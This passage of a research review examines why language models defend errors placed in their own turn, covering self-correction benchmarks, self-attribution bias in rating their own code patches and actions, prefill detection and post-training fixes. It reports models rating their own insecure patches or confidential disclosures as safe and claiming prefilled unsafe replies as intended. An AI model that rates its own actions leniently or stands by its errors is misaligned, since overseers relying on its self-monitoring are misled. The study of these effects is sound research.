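| Explanation | Move the error to the user's turn | Leave it there, but state that the model wrote it | Keep the label, but change who really wrote the text |
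|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent documents | Pull much weaker | Some pull returns | Little change |
| Exposure bias (plain form) | Hardly any change | Hardly any change | Pull changes |
| Persona | Pull much weaker | Some pull returns, if the statement is credible | Little change, unless the text sounds unlike the Assistant |
| Copying | No change | No change | No change |

### Planting the same error in both turns

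Tsui (2025) tested the first column directly in *Self-Correction Bench*, which has since been revised. Each test item consists of a question and a wrong answer. In one version, the wrong answer is a prefill in the assistant's turn, and the model continues from it. In the other, the same words follow the question in the user's turn, and the model replies in a new turn. An automated judge decides whether the model reached the right answer.

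Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − P(correct | error in the model's turn) / P(correct | error in the user's turn)

and sets it to zero if the model never corrects the user's version. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, reached the right answer to 65.2% of a set of school maths problems when the error was the user's and 1.9% when it was its own, so its blind spot was 97%. Dividing by the first figure is meant to set ignorance aside, because a model that cannot fix an error in either turn has no blind spot.

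The simplest of the three question sets, SCLI5 ("Self-Correct Like I am 5"), contains errors such as "1 + 1 = 3" or the wrong letter after A. For GSM8K-SC, GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake into each worked solution to a school maths problem. PRM800K-SC uses harder problems with real mistakes made by language models. The table gives the averages for 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering.

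| Question set | Items | Right after the user's error | Right after the same error in the model's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | 91.0% | 49.9% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | 88.1% | 18.3% |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | 62.0% | 20.0% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, two closed models that accept prefills. In four open models, it averaged 62.8% on logic puzzles and tracking shuffled objects.

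Copying cannot fully explain a gap this large, because the words to copy were identical in both versions. The gap also counts against plain exposure bias, since the model did not write the planted text in either version. Deference to the user evidently did not decide the outcome on these questions, although it may have lowered the user-turn scores a little. Models still got 9% of the trivial questions wrong after an error in the user's turn, and false statements in PHRBench's prompts also lowered accuracy, so an error still has some influence when it comes from the user.

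The results varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own turn and Qwen2.5 72B from 92%, but Qwen3 14B recovered from only 0.4%. These models must all have been pretrained on a great many ordinary documents, so the coherence of those documents can hardly explain the spread, and post-training is the more likely cause.

Part of the gap may arise because the model treats its own answer as finished, rather than because it defends the error. In Tsui's illustration, the model's turn contains "The answer is 3", and the model ends its turn there, perhaps because it has learnt to give short answers. When the same text comes from the user, the model has to write a reply, and a user who offers an answer to a sum seems to want it checked.

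*Self-Correction Bench* also measures the pull at its strongest, because Tsui chose errors that models can usually fix. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports somewhat better recovery from disturbed reasoning within one reply. Across four sets of maths problems, Llama 3.3 70B reached the right answer in 40% to 54% of cases, and the much smaller Command R7B in 7% to 21%. Those tests never placed the error in the user's turn, so they show that the pull is incomplete but don't measure the effect of the label.

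Tsui also tried the method on mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. The formula is uninformative for these errors because accuracy in the model's own turn is zero by definition. When he instead presented the errors as the user's, the same model fixed between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and the samples contained between 76 and 274 errors.

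Those figures are far below those in the snowballing study, where ChatGPT and GPT-4 rejected 67% and 87% of the false claims. That study's questions were much easier to settle, while Tsui's models had to find the mistake in a whole answer and replace it. Tsui treats his figures as a lower bound on what the models could have caught. The other 90% or so may be errors that the models did not know how to fix or would also have overlooked in anyone's work.

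### A direction for the speaker's role

Tsui looked for the effect of the label inside two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. He recorded the internal state at the last token of each planted error, once with the error in the assistant's turn and once with it in the user's, and averaged the differences:

d = average of (state in the model's turn − state in the user's turn)

From the middle layers onward, directions computed from different question sets were far more similar than expected by chance, so d seems to reflect the role and not the content of the question. He then left the error in the model's own turn and subtracted a multiple of d from the internal state at that one token, in one layer. This pushes the state towards what it would have been if the user had written the error. He used the direction from GSM8K-SC in every case.

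| Model and question set | No push | Push of strength 3 | Push of strength 5 | Error in the user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SCLI5 | 13.6% | 48.6% | 27.3% | 79.7% |
| Llama, GSM8K-SC | 1.9% | 25.8% | 31.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama, PRM800K-SC | 2.0% | 13.4% | 12.3% | 18.1% |
| Qwen, SCLI5 | 55.9% | 63.3% | 66.4% | 68.2% |
| Qwen, GSM8K-SC | 19.0% | 31.4% | 60.8% | 89.5% |
| Qwen, PRM800K-SC | 14.1% | 20.5% | 26.6% | 57.6% |

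(The figures are the share of right answers.)

The better of the two pushes closed between 29% and 71% of the gap to the user-turn score, except for Qwen on the trivial questions, where the gap was already small. Random pushes of the same size did much less. At strength 5, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if its own words were a message from the user.

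The intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, because it changed only the model's internal representation of the role and left the words in the context the same. On SCLI5, however, random pushes of strength 2 and 3 lowered Llama's score from 13.6% to zero, so Tsui's comparison with random pushes overstates the benefit. The fair measure is the rise from 13.6% to 48.6%. The direction d also does not explain everything, since adding the word "Wait" after an error helps a great deal but barely moves the state along d.

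### Is it the label or the position?

Tsui notes a limit of his design, which always changes role and position together. When the error is labelled as the assistant's, the model is in the middle of a turn, and when it is labelled as the user's, the model is starting a new one. He therefore restricts his claims to "conversational role" and makes none about authorship.

A new turn is a natural place to reconsider, whoever wrote the previous one. People who return to their own draft after a break also find mistakes they missed while writing. If position, rather than the label, explained most of the change in pull, a model might correct its own earlier turn almost as readily as a user's.

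Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put the same short neutral description in an assistant, user or system message, always followed by the same user request. The description's position stayed fixed, and only the message header differed, including any formatting that a model's template adds to assistant messages. They then compared the model's internal states across the three versions, using 75 held-out texts.

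In 13 of 25 open models, the assistant version differed clearly from the user and system versions, which were similar to each other. In the other 12, the assistant and user versions differed no more than the user and system versions did. So a label can matter even when position is held constant, but in many models the assistant's label has no special effect. The results for those 12 models roughly fit the coherent-document explanation, in which every speaker is marked and none is privileged. The results for the other 13 look more like what the persona view describes.

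Li and colleagues also transferred the mark from one version to another by editing eight directions in each layer. When asked who had written a message, six models no longer labelled it as their own if it had lost the mark, and they sometimes labelled a user's message as their own if it had received the mark. The models still answered at least 93% of unrelated multiplication questions correctly, so the edits had not damaged them in general.

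The mark seems to come from training, since Qwen3.8-27B has it and two earlier models with the same architecture do not. It can also depend on small formatting details. Qwen's template inserts an empty reasoning block into an earlier assistant message. When Li and colleagues left the block out, the probability that the model would claim to have written its own message, when answering without reasoning, fell from 79% to 10%. The model may therefore treat more than the word "assistant" as a label.

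These texts contained no errors, so the study doesn't show that the mark makes a model defend anything. In models that appear in both studies, the mark and the blind spot don't always seem to go together. Phi-4 has both. On PRM800K-SC, it was right 71.4% of the time after a user's error but only 9.2% after the same error in its own turn. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B also has the mark, at least at the point where it begins its answer, but Tsui found almost no blind spot in it. The missing experiment would put Tsui's errors into Li's layout, so that a new turn always follows the error and only the label varies.

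### Rating one's own work

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) used a different test in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They had ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, rate completed actions such as code patches and steps taken on a computer. The models rated these for correctness or risk, usually on a scale from 0 to 10.

The researchers presented the same action in several ways. In the baseline, it appeared in the user's turn of a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appeared in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply. The previous-turn format partly addresses the concern about position, because the model starts a new turn as it does in the baseline.

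One set of actions could be checked for correctness because the models wrote patches for real software bugs, and the project's own tests showed which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues summarise the ratings with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means every working patch was rated above every broken one, and 0.5 means the ratings were no better than guessing.

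When GPT-5 rated patches it had written, it rated a working patch above a broken one about 99% of the time if the patches appeared in the user's turn. This fell to about 92% in the previous-turn format and 89% in the same-turn format, where the patches appeared in its own turn. Ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones, which may be partly because a patch already rated 9 has little room to rise.

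Some individual ratings moved much further. In a simulation of office email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 in the baseline and 0 when the disclosure was its own action. Large reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. In another setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the format implied that the model had written the patch.

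In coding, however, the bias required both that the model had written the patch and that the patch was in the assistant's turn. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 even with the patches in the assistant's turn. Across pairs of models, the inflated ratings were concentrated where models rated their own work.

No row of the table of predictions matches this result. Plain exposure bias correctly predicts that the source matters, but it wrongly implies that a model should also misjudge its own patch in the user's turn, where GPT-5 scored 0.99. The coherent-document and persona explanations correctly predict that the label matters, but they do not predict that the effect vanishes for another model's code under the same label. A supporter of the persona view can say that the other model's code did not look like the Assistant's work, but that depends on whether a model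 can tell its own writing from a substitute, which the label experiments do not show.

The need for both conditions was also less strict outside coding. The label still noticeably shifted ratings of computer-use scenarios that the models had not written. In a test using ready-made essays on ethical questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku rated the essays 0.74 points more leniently when they carried its own label, while Gemma 3 27B rated them 2.42 points more harshly. Seven of the ten models were harsher on average, although lenient shifts were more common overall. Perhaps some models treat an objectionable essay under their own label as a mistake to disown. If so, the label can affect ratings without pulling the model towards agreement.

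This design also has confounds. A model that rates its own patch has read the task and the steps that led to the patch, while in the baseline it sees only the finished work. A reader of the blog post on the study, *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked how much of the effect comes from this lead-up and how much from the rated text appearing twice in the context. Another commenter compared the bias to a human weakness that the model simulates well, which is close to the coherent-document explanation.

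An experiment on proofreading suggests that context matters less when the errors are planted. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, hid 150 errors in 30 documents, programs and scripts, and had a model look for them either in the session that had produced the work or in a fresh one. The F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct, was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% for one review in the original session, a difference that could be due to chance. A second review in the original session did clearly worse, at 21.7%. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) adds that the first two conditions differ both in context and in whether the reviewer can see the original request, so even a larger gap would have been hard to interpret.

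### Saying who wrote it

In Khullar's study, stating who wrote a text mostly did not have the same effect as the label, though it might be expected to if the label works by showing who is speaking. The researchers kept insecure patches in the user's turn and told the model that it had written them, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote them. The average ratings under these wordings were typically within half a point of each other on the 10-point scale.

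Other tests gave similar results. *The Quiet Bundling*, a post about coding agents, describes giving two agents 25 pieces of Python code randomly credited to Claude, OpenAI's Codex, a human programmer or nobody. Neither agent clearly favoured code credited to its own company. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, telling the model that a transcript was written by Claude changed its ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10. The same was true of Claude Opus 4.6, but the older and smaller Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism.

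By contrast, the pull disappeared in the latitude test described earlier when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma 3 12B that the visible first answer had come from a different model of similar size. Gemma changed that answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. When Gemma took the first answer for its own, seeing it had cut the rate by more than half. A careful reasoner would do the reverse, because another model's answer is some evidence about a city's latitude and one's own is none.

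The two findings are compatible if a statement can remove the impression that the model wrote a text but cannot easily create it. When a patch appears in the first message of a new conversation, nothing else indicates that the model wrote it, so the user's claim that it did may have little effect. A claim that another system gave an answer needs no such support. This explanation is only a guess, since the tasks also differ. Kumaran's model chose between two options, while Khullar's models gave ratings. Copying cannot explain Kumaran's result, because a copying circuit would have found the first answer in the context whatever the user said about its origin.

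### Why reasoning helps with one effect and not the other

Models that reason at length before answering had a small blind spot in Tsui's test, and sometimes a negative one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B answered 91.6% of the GSM8K-SC problems correctly after an error in its own turn and 88.9% after the same error in the user's. Qwen3 32B can run with reasoning on or off. After errors in its own turn, it was right 4.5% of the time with reasoning off and 89.4% with it on, averaged over the three question sets. Pretraining was the same in both modes, so post-training can evidently teach a model to override whatever habit pretraining left.

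Khullar and colleagues nevertheless found the bias in reasoning models. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more thinking tokens before it rated insecure code did not consistently reduce the bias.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers varied different things. Tsui compared models or modes post-trained for long reasoning with ones that were not. Khullar varied the amount of thinking within a single model that already had such training. Ordinary collections of example conversations contain almost no self-correction words such as "wait" or "hold on" (the median example has none), while in two large collections generated by reasoning models, the median example has 30 in one and 170 in the other. If a model learns to catch errors from text like that in the latter collections, giving it more tokens may not help much.

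The tasks also differ in how much further thinking can help. After a planted "1 + 1 = 3", a reasoning model can redo the sum and get 2. It can't check a risk rating from 0 to 10 that way, and thinking further may only repeat the reasons for the action. Lack of information cannot explain the result in the coding test, since GPT-5 sorted the same patches almost perfectly when they appeared in the user's turn.

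Who wrote the text may matter most. Tsui inserted errors into the text, and a model may easily reject an error it didn't write, even one labelled as its own. Khullar's models judged their own work, and the bias in coding was strongest there. Tsui also tested models on their own mistakes, but used only small models without long reasoning. Repeating that test on a reasoning model, with errors from its own final answers labelled as the user's, would show whether reasoning removes the pull or only helps a model reject text it didn't write.

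## Does a model treat text it wrote differently from text placed in its turn?

The bias Khullar and colleagues found in coding was strongest when models rated their own patches, so experiments with planted errors may not show how a model treats its own errors.

A network has no memory of writing anything, so it can respond to a text's origin only through clues in the text, such as its wording. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of models' cognitive abilities, accordingly treats self-recognition as inferring authorship from statistical regularities rather than remembering it.

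A pure next-token predictor would use such clues to identify any author, but it would not learn to single itself out, since its own writing plays no part in pretraining. If a model reacts specially to its own writing, the cause must be post-training or the fact that its own writing is easy for it to predict. Under the coherent-document explanation, a base model should therefore show no special reaction. Under exposure bias, it should make worse predictions after its own text. On the persona view, the reaction depends on whether the text sounds like the Assistant.

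### Certainty on a model's own text

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, compared how certain models are of the next token after different kinds of text. Their measure is entropy, the spread of the model's probabilities:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all the tokens that could come next. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 when two are equally likely. (The unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat.)

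The main model was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained open model from Meta. On its own chat replies, the median entropy of its next-token predictions was 0.02 nats, equivalent to giving one token a probability of 99.7% and another the rest. On ordinary web text, the median was 1.74 nats, roughly equivalent to an even choice among six tokens.

The texts behind those two figures differ in author, format and kind of writing. For a fairer comparison, the researchers had Llama read answers to the same 20 questions (how vaccines work, what dark matter is), written by Llama and four other post-trained models. They put each answer in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn, or in plain text with no chat format. Llama was most certain on its own answers in all three positions, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn. Llama's answers might be easy for any model to predict, so the researchers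 then had each of the five models read all the answers, and each was most certain on its own.

The gap is near zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reaches 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. (The paper's abstract puts entropy three to four times lower on a model's own text across size classes, which does not fit the smallest models.)

Llama's base model showed no such gap on the same answers, but the post-trained model had written them, so this did not test the base model on its own text. OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, allows a better test because its developers released a version from each stage of training. Each version processed its own text and that of the other models.

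| Stage of training | In the assistant's turn | In the user's turn or plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No gap | No gap |
| After supervised fine-tuning | More certain on its own text | Less certain on its own text |
| After preference training | More certain on its own text | More certain on its own text |
| After reinforcement learning | Gap widens | Gap widens most |

Supervised fine-tuning creates the effect only under the assistant's label, and after preference training the effect no longer depends on the label. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model must train on its own output before it reacts to it, because both methods train on text from other sources. G. and Lindsey were also surprised. They suggest that what matters may be that post-training usually trains only the assistant's replies, or that developers select those replies for quality.

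The base model is the most relevant to the question of exposure bias because it has been trained only with teacher forcing. It was at least as certain on its own text as on other models' text. This doesn't show that its predictions were equally good, since a model can be certain and wrong, but it is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that a model's own text barely harms its predictions.

### Why unsurprising text makes a model more certain

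G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to surprise, S, which is the log loss for the token that appeared. They gave a model a context with entropy H, appended one possible next token, and measured the entropy of the following prediction, H′. Repeating this with likelier and less likely tokens gave a roughly linear relation:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

When a model samples from its own probabilities, its average surprise, S, equals its entropy, H, so comparing S with H shows whether a token was more or less surprising than expected. The sensitivity a was similar for a post-trained model in a chat, the same model on web text, and the base model on web text. The constant β was strongly negative in the chat and near zero in the other two cases.

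Suppose a is 0.3, β is −0.4 in a chat and zero elsewhere, and the entropy is now 0.5 nats (all invented figures).

| Surprise of the next token | Entropy afterwards, in a chat | Entropy afterwards, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (less than expected) | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 (as expected) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 (more than expected) | 0.60 | 0.80 |

In a chat, certainty grows even when the text is exactly as surprising as the model's predictions imply, but elsewhere it grows only when the text is less surprising than that. Sampling at a low temperature produces less surprising text because it favours likely tokens. Llama's base model became more certain as it wrote at low temperatures, while its entropy stayed roughly flat at a temperature of 1. So the link between surprise and certainty already exists after pretraining, and post-training adds to it.

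The author-mixture formula suggests that a model would treat the two kinds of text differently. Text that keeps matching a predictor's predictions supports the author that the predictor already gave the highest probability, which makes the next words less uncertain.

To check for a causal link, G. and Lindsey found patterns in Llama's internal state that track the surprise of the latest token. Pushing the state towards low surprise lowered the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing it towards high surprise raised it. Patterns that track entropy itself had almost no influence, since pushing the state along their whole range of 0.93 nats changed the output entropy by only about 0.04 nats. They do not know how the surprise signal changes the output.

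Describing the whole effect as models recognising their own text may be too strong. A network that compares each token with its last prediction needs no notion of authorship. Another writer's text would have the same effect if it happened to use the words the model expected.

### Is certainty another source of consistency pressure?

G. and Lindsey measured how certain the model was, not whether it persisted in its errors. They asked for explanations of familiar subjects and did not count false claims or retractions. Entropy also measures only how concentrated the probabilities are, not which words are most likely.

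Greater certainty should favor whichever continuation is already more likely. Suppose that after a false claim a model gives a 90% probability to supporting the claim and 10% to retracting it. If greater certainty squares both numbers and rescales them to add up to 100%, the chance of a retraction falls to 1.2%. If a model starts with 60% for a retraction, the same sharpening raises it to 69%. So sharpening could strengthen a tendency to stay consistent that has some other cause, but it could not create one. The models that Yang and Jia tested seldom retracted their own wrong answers, so sharpening would probably make their retractions even rarer.

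If so, experiments with planted errors understate the pull toward consistency. A model gives a planted "1 + 1 = 3" a very low probability, and reading it should make the model less certain of what comes next. By contrast, when GPT-4 opened with a wrong "No" under greedy decoding, "No" was the most probable token. Researchers could test this by taking a model's own wrong answers, having another model reword them, and putting both versions in the assistant's turn. If the text's probability matters, the model should retract the reworded errors more often, although they make the same claims.

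### Text that conflicts with the model's plan

Inserted text can also conflict with what a model was about to write. G. and Lindsey gave Llama open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and sampled 50 replies to each. In all eight subjects tested, the post-trained model's replies concentrated on far fewer topics than the base model's. When they started the post-trained model's reply with "Haggis is", the rest of the reply had higher entropy than when the user had asked about haggis. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because the inserted words narrowed a choice of topic that was still open.

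Llama could also report that text had been inserted. In another test, the researchers warned it that someone might have written the start of its reply and asked it to end with a verdict. In five subjects where short insertions reliably triggered detection, it gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. The researchers then replaced what Llama had stored while reading the user's request with what it would have stored for a request about the inserted topic. The probability fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. In all eight subjects, the opposite swap made Llama label replies it had written freely as prefilled, at least for some timings of the swap.

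The swap changed Llama's verdict on whether it had written the reply, even when the swap was made after the reply was complete. Llama therefore seems to compare the reply with its stored plan only when it is about to give that verdict. The part of the swap that affected the surprise and entropy patterns did not change the verdict, and the rest changed it as much as the full swap did. A model may therefore be less certain after text it didn't write without being able to report that the text is foreign, or be able to report this without being less certain.

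### How often models disown inserted text

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied the same ability in stronger models. They looked for questions on which a model has a stable preference, such as whether it prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept only those where it chose the same option in all seven rewordings. For Claude Opus 4.5, 652 of 1,527 questions passed. They then placed text arguing for the other option in the assistant's turn, as either unfinished reasoning, the first 25 words or so of an answer, or a complete earlier reply. They recorded whether the model returned to its preference, and afterwards asked it whether any of its text had come from someone else.

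| Inserted text (Claude Opus 4.5) | Disowned it | Disowned it when it imitated the model's natural replies | Disowned it but followed it | Returned to its preference without disowning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished reasoning | 34% | 6% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of an answer | 35% | 0% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier reply | 9% | 0% | 4% | 28% |

Claude Opus 4.5 never denied writing text that it had written in the conversation. The measured rates of detecting inserted text are probably too low, because the model had to answer in one word. When it could reason first, its accuracy at telling inserted reasoning from its own, averaged over the two kinds of text, rose from 72% to 96%.

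Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the inserted text in this table under instructions to argue for a given option. When the model later denied having written the text, it was right that it had not written it in that conversation, but it was still the author. When the researchers showed it five of its natural replies to imitate, it wrote insertions that it later almost never denied writing. The model therefore detects text that it would not have written at that point in the conversation, and it accepts a good enough imitation as its own.

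Wang and colleagues compared inserted text that agreed or conflicted with a model's preference, in the model's own wording or another model's. For Claude Opus 4.5, another model's wording multiplied the odds of disowning the text by 4.7, and a conflict with its preference multiplied them by 1.7. If the model would otherwise disown 10% of insertions, another model's wording would raise that to 34%, and a conflict would raise it to 16%. The conflict multiplied the odds of returning to the preference by 32, while wording made little difference. Part of that increase is built in, because a model has nothing to return to when the inserted text already agrees with its preference.

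Style was also the main factor in detection for the two smaller Claude models, but Gemini 3 Flash reacted to the conflict rather than the wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 almost never disowned ordinary insertions, though some of them did when the style was strange enough. Gemma disowned 1% of insertions written in all capitals and 96% of those in a cutesy internet dialect.

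A model can also recognize that a text is not its own and still be influenced by it. In 28% of the trials with an inserted opening, Claude Opus 4.5 continued in the direction of the opening and then, when asked, said it had not written it. If Claude makes the comparison only when asked, as Llama seems to, it would not have the result while writing.

A model can also reject text placed in its turn without recognizing that it didn't write it. On questions about ethics and AI safety, Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned inserted reasoning in 87% of trials, compared with 49% on everyday preferences, even though its accuracy at detecting the insertions fell to 53%, near chance. In one trial, an inserted reply called it immoral to wake a niece for school. The model disagreed, so it answered that waking her was fine and described the earlier reply as its own overthinking.

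Models rarely say unprompted that they suspect earlier text isn't theirs, which is mostly good news for experiments with planted errors. When Wang and colleagues replaced earlier assistant turns in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 remarked on the change. In longer transcripts of software work, some models' answers about authorship also depended on whether the work had succeeded or on stray formatting tags.

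In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) found that when a prefill had drawn unsafe replies out of ten open models, the models claimed 25% of those replies were intended. When they disowned a reply, they mostly cited safety rules.

### The Assistant as the point of comparison

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, a companion to the work of G. and Lindsey, tests which text a model identifies as its own when it plays a character. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. It then judged, both as each character and as the default Assistant, whether it had written the summaries.

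As the Assistant, the model gave a probability of 85% to 88% that it had written its own normal summaries, 89% for the librarian's and 5% for the pirate's. It was similarly confident about summaries from its base model, so it seems to identify as its own any text it could plausibly have written. Well-known passages it had memorised, such as Shakespeare, got a probability near zero even though its entropy on them is very low, so low entropy alone can't be what makes it identify a text as its own.

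A better predictor of the Assistant's answers was the difference between its entropy on a character's text and that character's entropy on the same text (r = −0.81). The larger the gap, the less often the Assistant claimed the text. The obvious extension is to compare any two characters in this way, but it failed for the more theatrical ones. Their claims followed a different quantity:

entropy of the Assistant on the text − entropy of the current character on the text

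The pirate tended to claim to have written a text if it was easier to predict for a pirate than for the Assistant, whoever actually wrote it. This would explain why the pirate gave a 97% probability to having written the dragon's summaries, while the dragon gave 30% to having written the pirate's.

Replacing the Assistant in the formula with each of the 22 other characters tested how special it is as a reference. The Assistant was among the three best references for seven of the eight most theatrical characters, which are far from it, and no other character did as well overall. It was a poor reference for characters close to it, such as the professor, ranking between 15th and 22nd of 23.

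The paper's explanation, which it labels speculative, resembles the author-mixture formula. A character asked about a text weighs two hypotheses, that it wrote the text or that someone else, represented by the Assistant, did. In another experiment, Llama answered a question about the night sky as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, then reread the answers under an instruction to be a helpful assistant. The answers were at first two to three times as surprising to the model as under the original instruction. The gap shrank steadily over about 80 tokens, which fits the idea that the model was updating its estimate of who was speaking. If so, a few sentences in the wrong voice could shift a model partly away from the Assistant.

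All of this comes from one model, and the results seem to conflict with those of the companion paper. Pushing Llama's internal state along an entropy pattern took it from almost never claiming authorship to almost always claiming it, but in the prefill test the entropy and surprise patterns had no effect on the verdict. This may be because judging a quoted summary and checking one's own reply are different tasks.

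### Acting or simulating?

G. and Lindsey interpret their results as a shift from simulation to "enaction". A base model predicts characters from the outside, while a post-trained model, in their account, comes to treat the Assistant's words as its own actions, which will become its later input. Such a model would benefit from detecting when it is the one writing, planning ahead and keeping the randomness of sampling low.

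The persona selection model, in which post-training refines one of many characters, can explain much of this without the extra step. If post-training supplies a lot of evidence about one character, the language model should be more certain what that character will write next, and less certain after text that fits the character badly. Qwen's Assistant and Llama's Assistant would then be slightly different characters, so each would be easier for its own model to continue. Results with other characters support this reading. When G. and Lindsey had all five models play a pirate or a scientist, each model was still most certain on its own text. Llama was more certain when the same character wrote and read the text, and most certain when that character was the default Assistant.

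Wang's imitation test also supports this simpler reading, since inserted text needed only to sound like the model to pass as its own. But no experiment of this kind could show that a model responds to authorship itself, because a network's only input is the text.

The strongest evidence for enaction is that the model stores a plan. In the game of twenty questions that Shanahan and colleagues describe, the model has no object in mind and only keeps its answers compatible with one another. By contrast, when Llama was asked to think of a food, it had largely settled on one before its first word, and it used a record from that moment to judge its reply. However, a concentrated prediction is hard to tell apart from a decision, and the test used eight simple subjects and an older model. G. and Lindsey also did not test whether a model chooses its words for their effect on its own later input, which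 acting would add to predicting.

A stored plan could help a model detect some of its false claims. If the model was about to write "prime" but sampling happened to produce "not prime", the plan would conflict with the reply, and the model could use that conflict to detect the error. If it was already heading for "not prime", as GPT-4 was under greedy decoding, there would be no conflict. Enaction therefore predicts more retractions after unlucky draws than after confident mistakes, but nobody has yet compared the two.

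## Which fixes does each explanation recommend, and which of them work?

According to the coherent-document explanation, a model defends its errors because it learnt from writers who seldom took anything back. Adding training text in which writers notice and correct their own mistakes should therefore help, regardless of who wrote it. Having the model reason before it answers should also help, because it would have no answer to defend while it reasons.

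On the exposure-bias explanation, the model lacks practice at recovering from its own mistakes. It needs to train on its own output, with some signal of what to do after a mistake. Training on corrections of other writers' mistakes should help much less. On the persona view, developers should train the Assistant as a character who readily admits error, or present the mistake as another speaker's.

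| Explanation | Should help | Should help little |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent documents | Text whose authors correct themselves; reasoning before the answer | The model's own text without corrections |
| Exposure bias | The model's own text, with guidance on what comes next | Corrections of other writers' mistakes |
| Persona | A more candid Assistant; moving the mistake to another speaker | Corrections by characters unlike the Assistant |
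| Copying | Deleting the mistake from the context | Moving the mistake to another speaker |

All four predict that deleting the mistake will weaken the pull, so a success there says little about the cause.

### Correction words in training data

Tsui counted words and phrases that often introduce a correction ("Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on", "Alternatively" and "Hmm") in example conversations that developers use for fine-tuning.

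| Collection | Median per example | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary collections, including OpenAssistant and UltraFeedback | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mixture-of-Thoughts (written by reasoning models) | 30 | 202 | 273 |
| OpenThoughts3 (written by reasoning models) | 170 | 278 | 326 |

These counts are per example, not per thousand words, and reasoning models write long replies, so length explains part of the difference. A median of zero for words as common as "but" also suggests that the count covers only some uses, perhaps capitalised words at the start of a sentence. Even so, the ordinary collections contain very few visible changes of mind. Tsui attributes this to people who write or rate example replies preferring polished ones, a preference that synthetic examples inherit. This is the coherent-document explanation applied to post-training.

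To test it, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from Mixture-of-Thoughts, each at most 1,024 tokens. He used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The blind spot, which is how much less often a model corrects an error in its own turn than the same error in the user's, fell by 76.0% on average.

| Question set | Right after an error in its own turn: before | After | Right after the user's error: before | After |
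|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 (trivial questions) | 13.6% | 61.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K-SC (school maths) | 1.9% | 36.3% | 65.2% | 55.6% |
| PRM800K-SC (harder maths) | 2.0% | 23.2% | 18.1% | 29.5% |

The fine-tuned model recovered from errors in its own turn far more often. But on two of the three sets it became worse at fixing errors in the user's turn, which also shrinks the blind spot because the formula divides by the user-turn score. On GSM8K-SC the blind spot fell from 97% to 35%, but it would have fallen only to 44% if the user-turn score had not changed.

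More than 98% of the examples came from subjects other than maths, because the length limit removed most of the long mathematical ones. The improvement on maths questions therefore probably reflects a general habit of rechecking rather than new mathematical knowledge. DeepSeek's two distilled Llama models, which the company fine-tuned on 600,000 reasoning examples, had blind spots 84.1% smaller on average than the models Tsui compared them with.

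Llama didn't write any of these examples, but reading them removed most of its blind spot. On a strict exposure-bias account, another model's mistakes and corrections should not have helped much. The persona view explains the result better, because each example shows the Assistant doubting itself and is therefore evidence that the Assistant is a character who does that. The result suggests that what the text says matters more than who wrote it, but it cannot distinguish the coherent-document explanation from the persona view.

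Tian Ye and colleagues put the corrections into pretraining in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2* (2024). They trained small models from scratch on synthetic school maths problems. Some solutions contained a wrong step, followed immediately by a marker retracting it and then the right step. These models solved more problems than models pretrained on error-free solutions. The inserted mistakes need not hurt accuracy, because under greedy decoding a model avoids them as long as each wrong step stays less likely than the right one.

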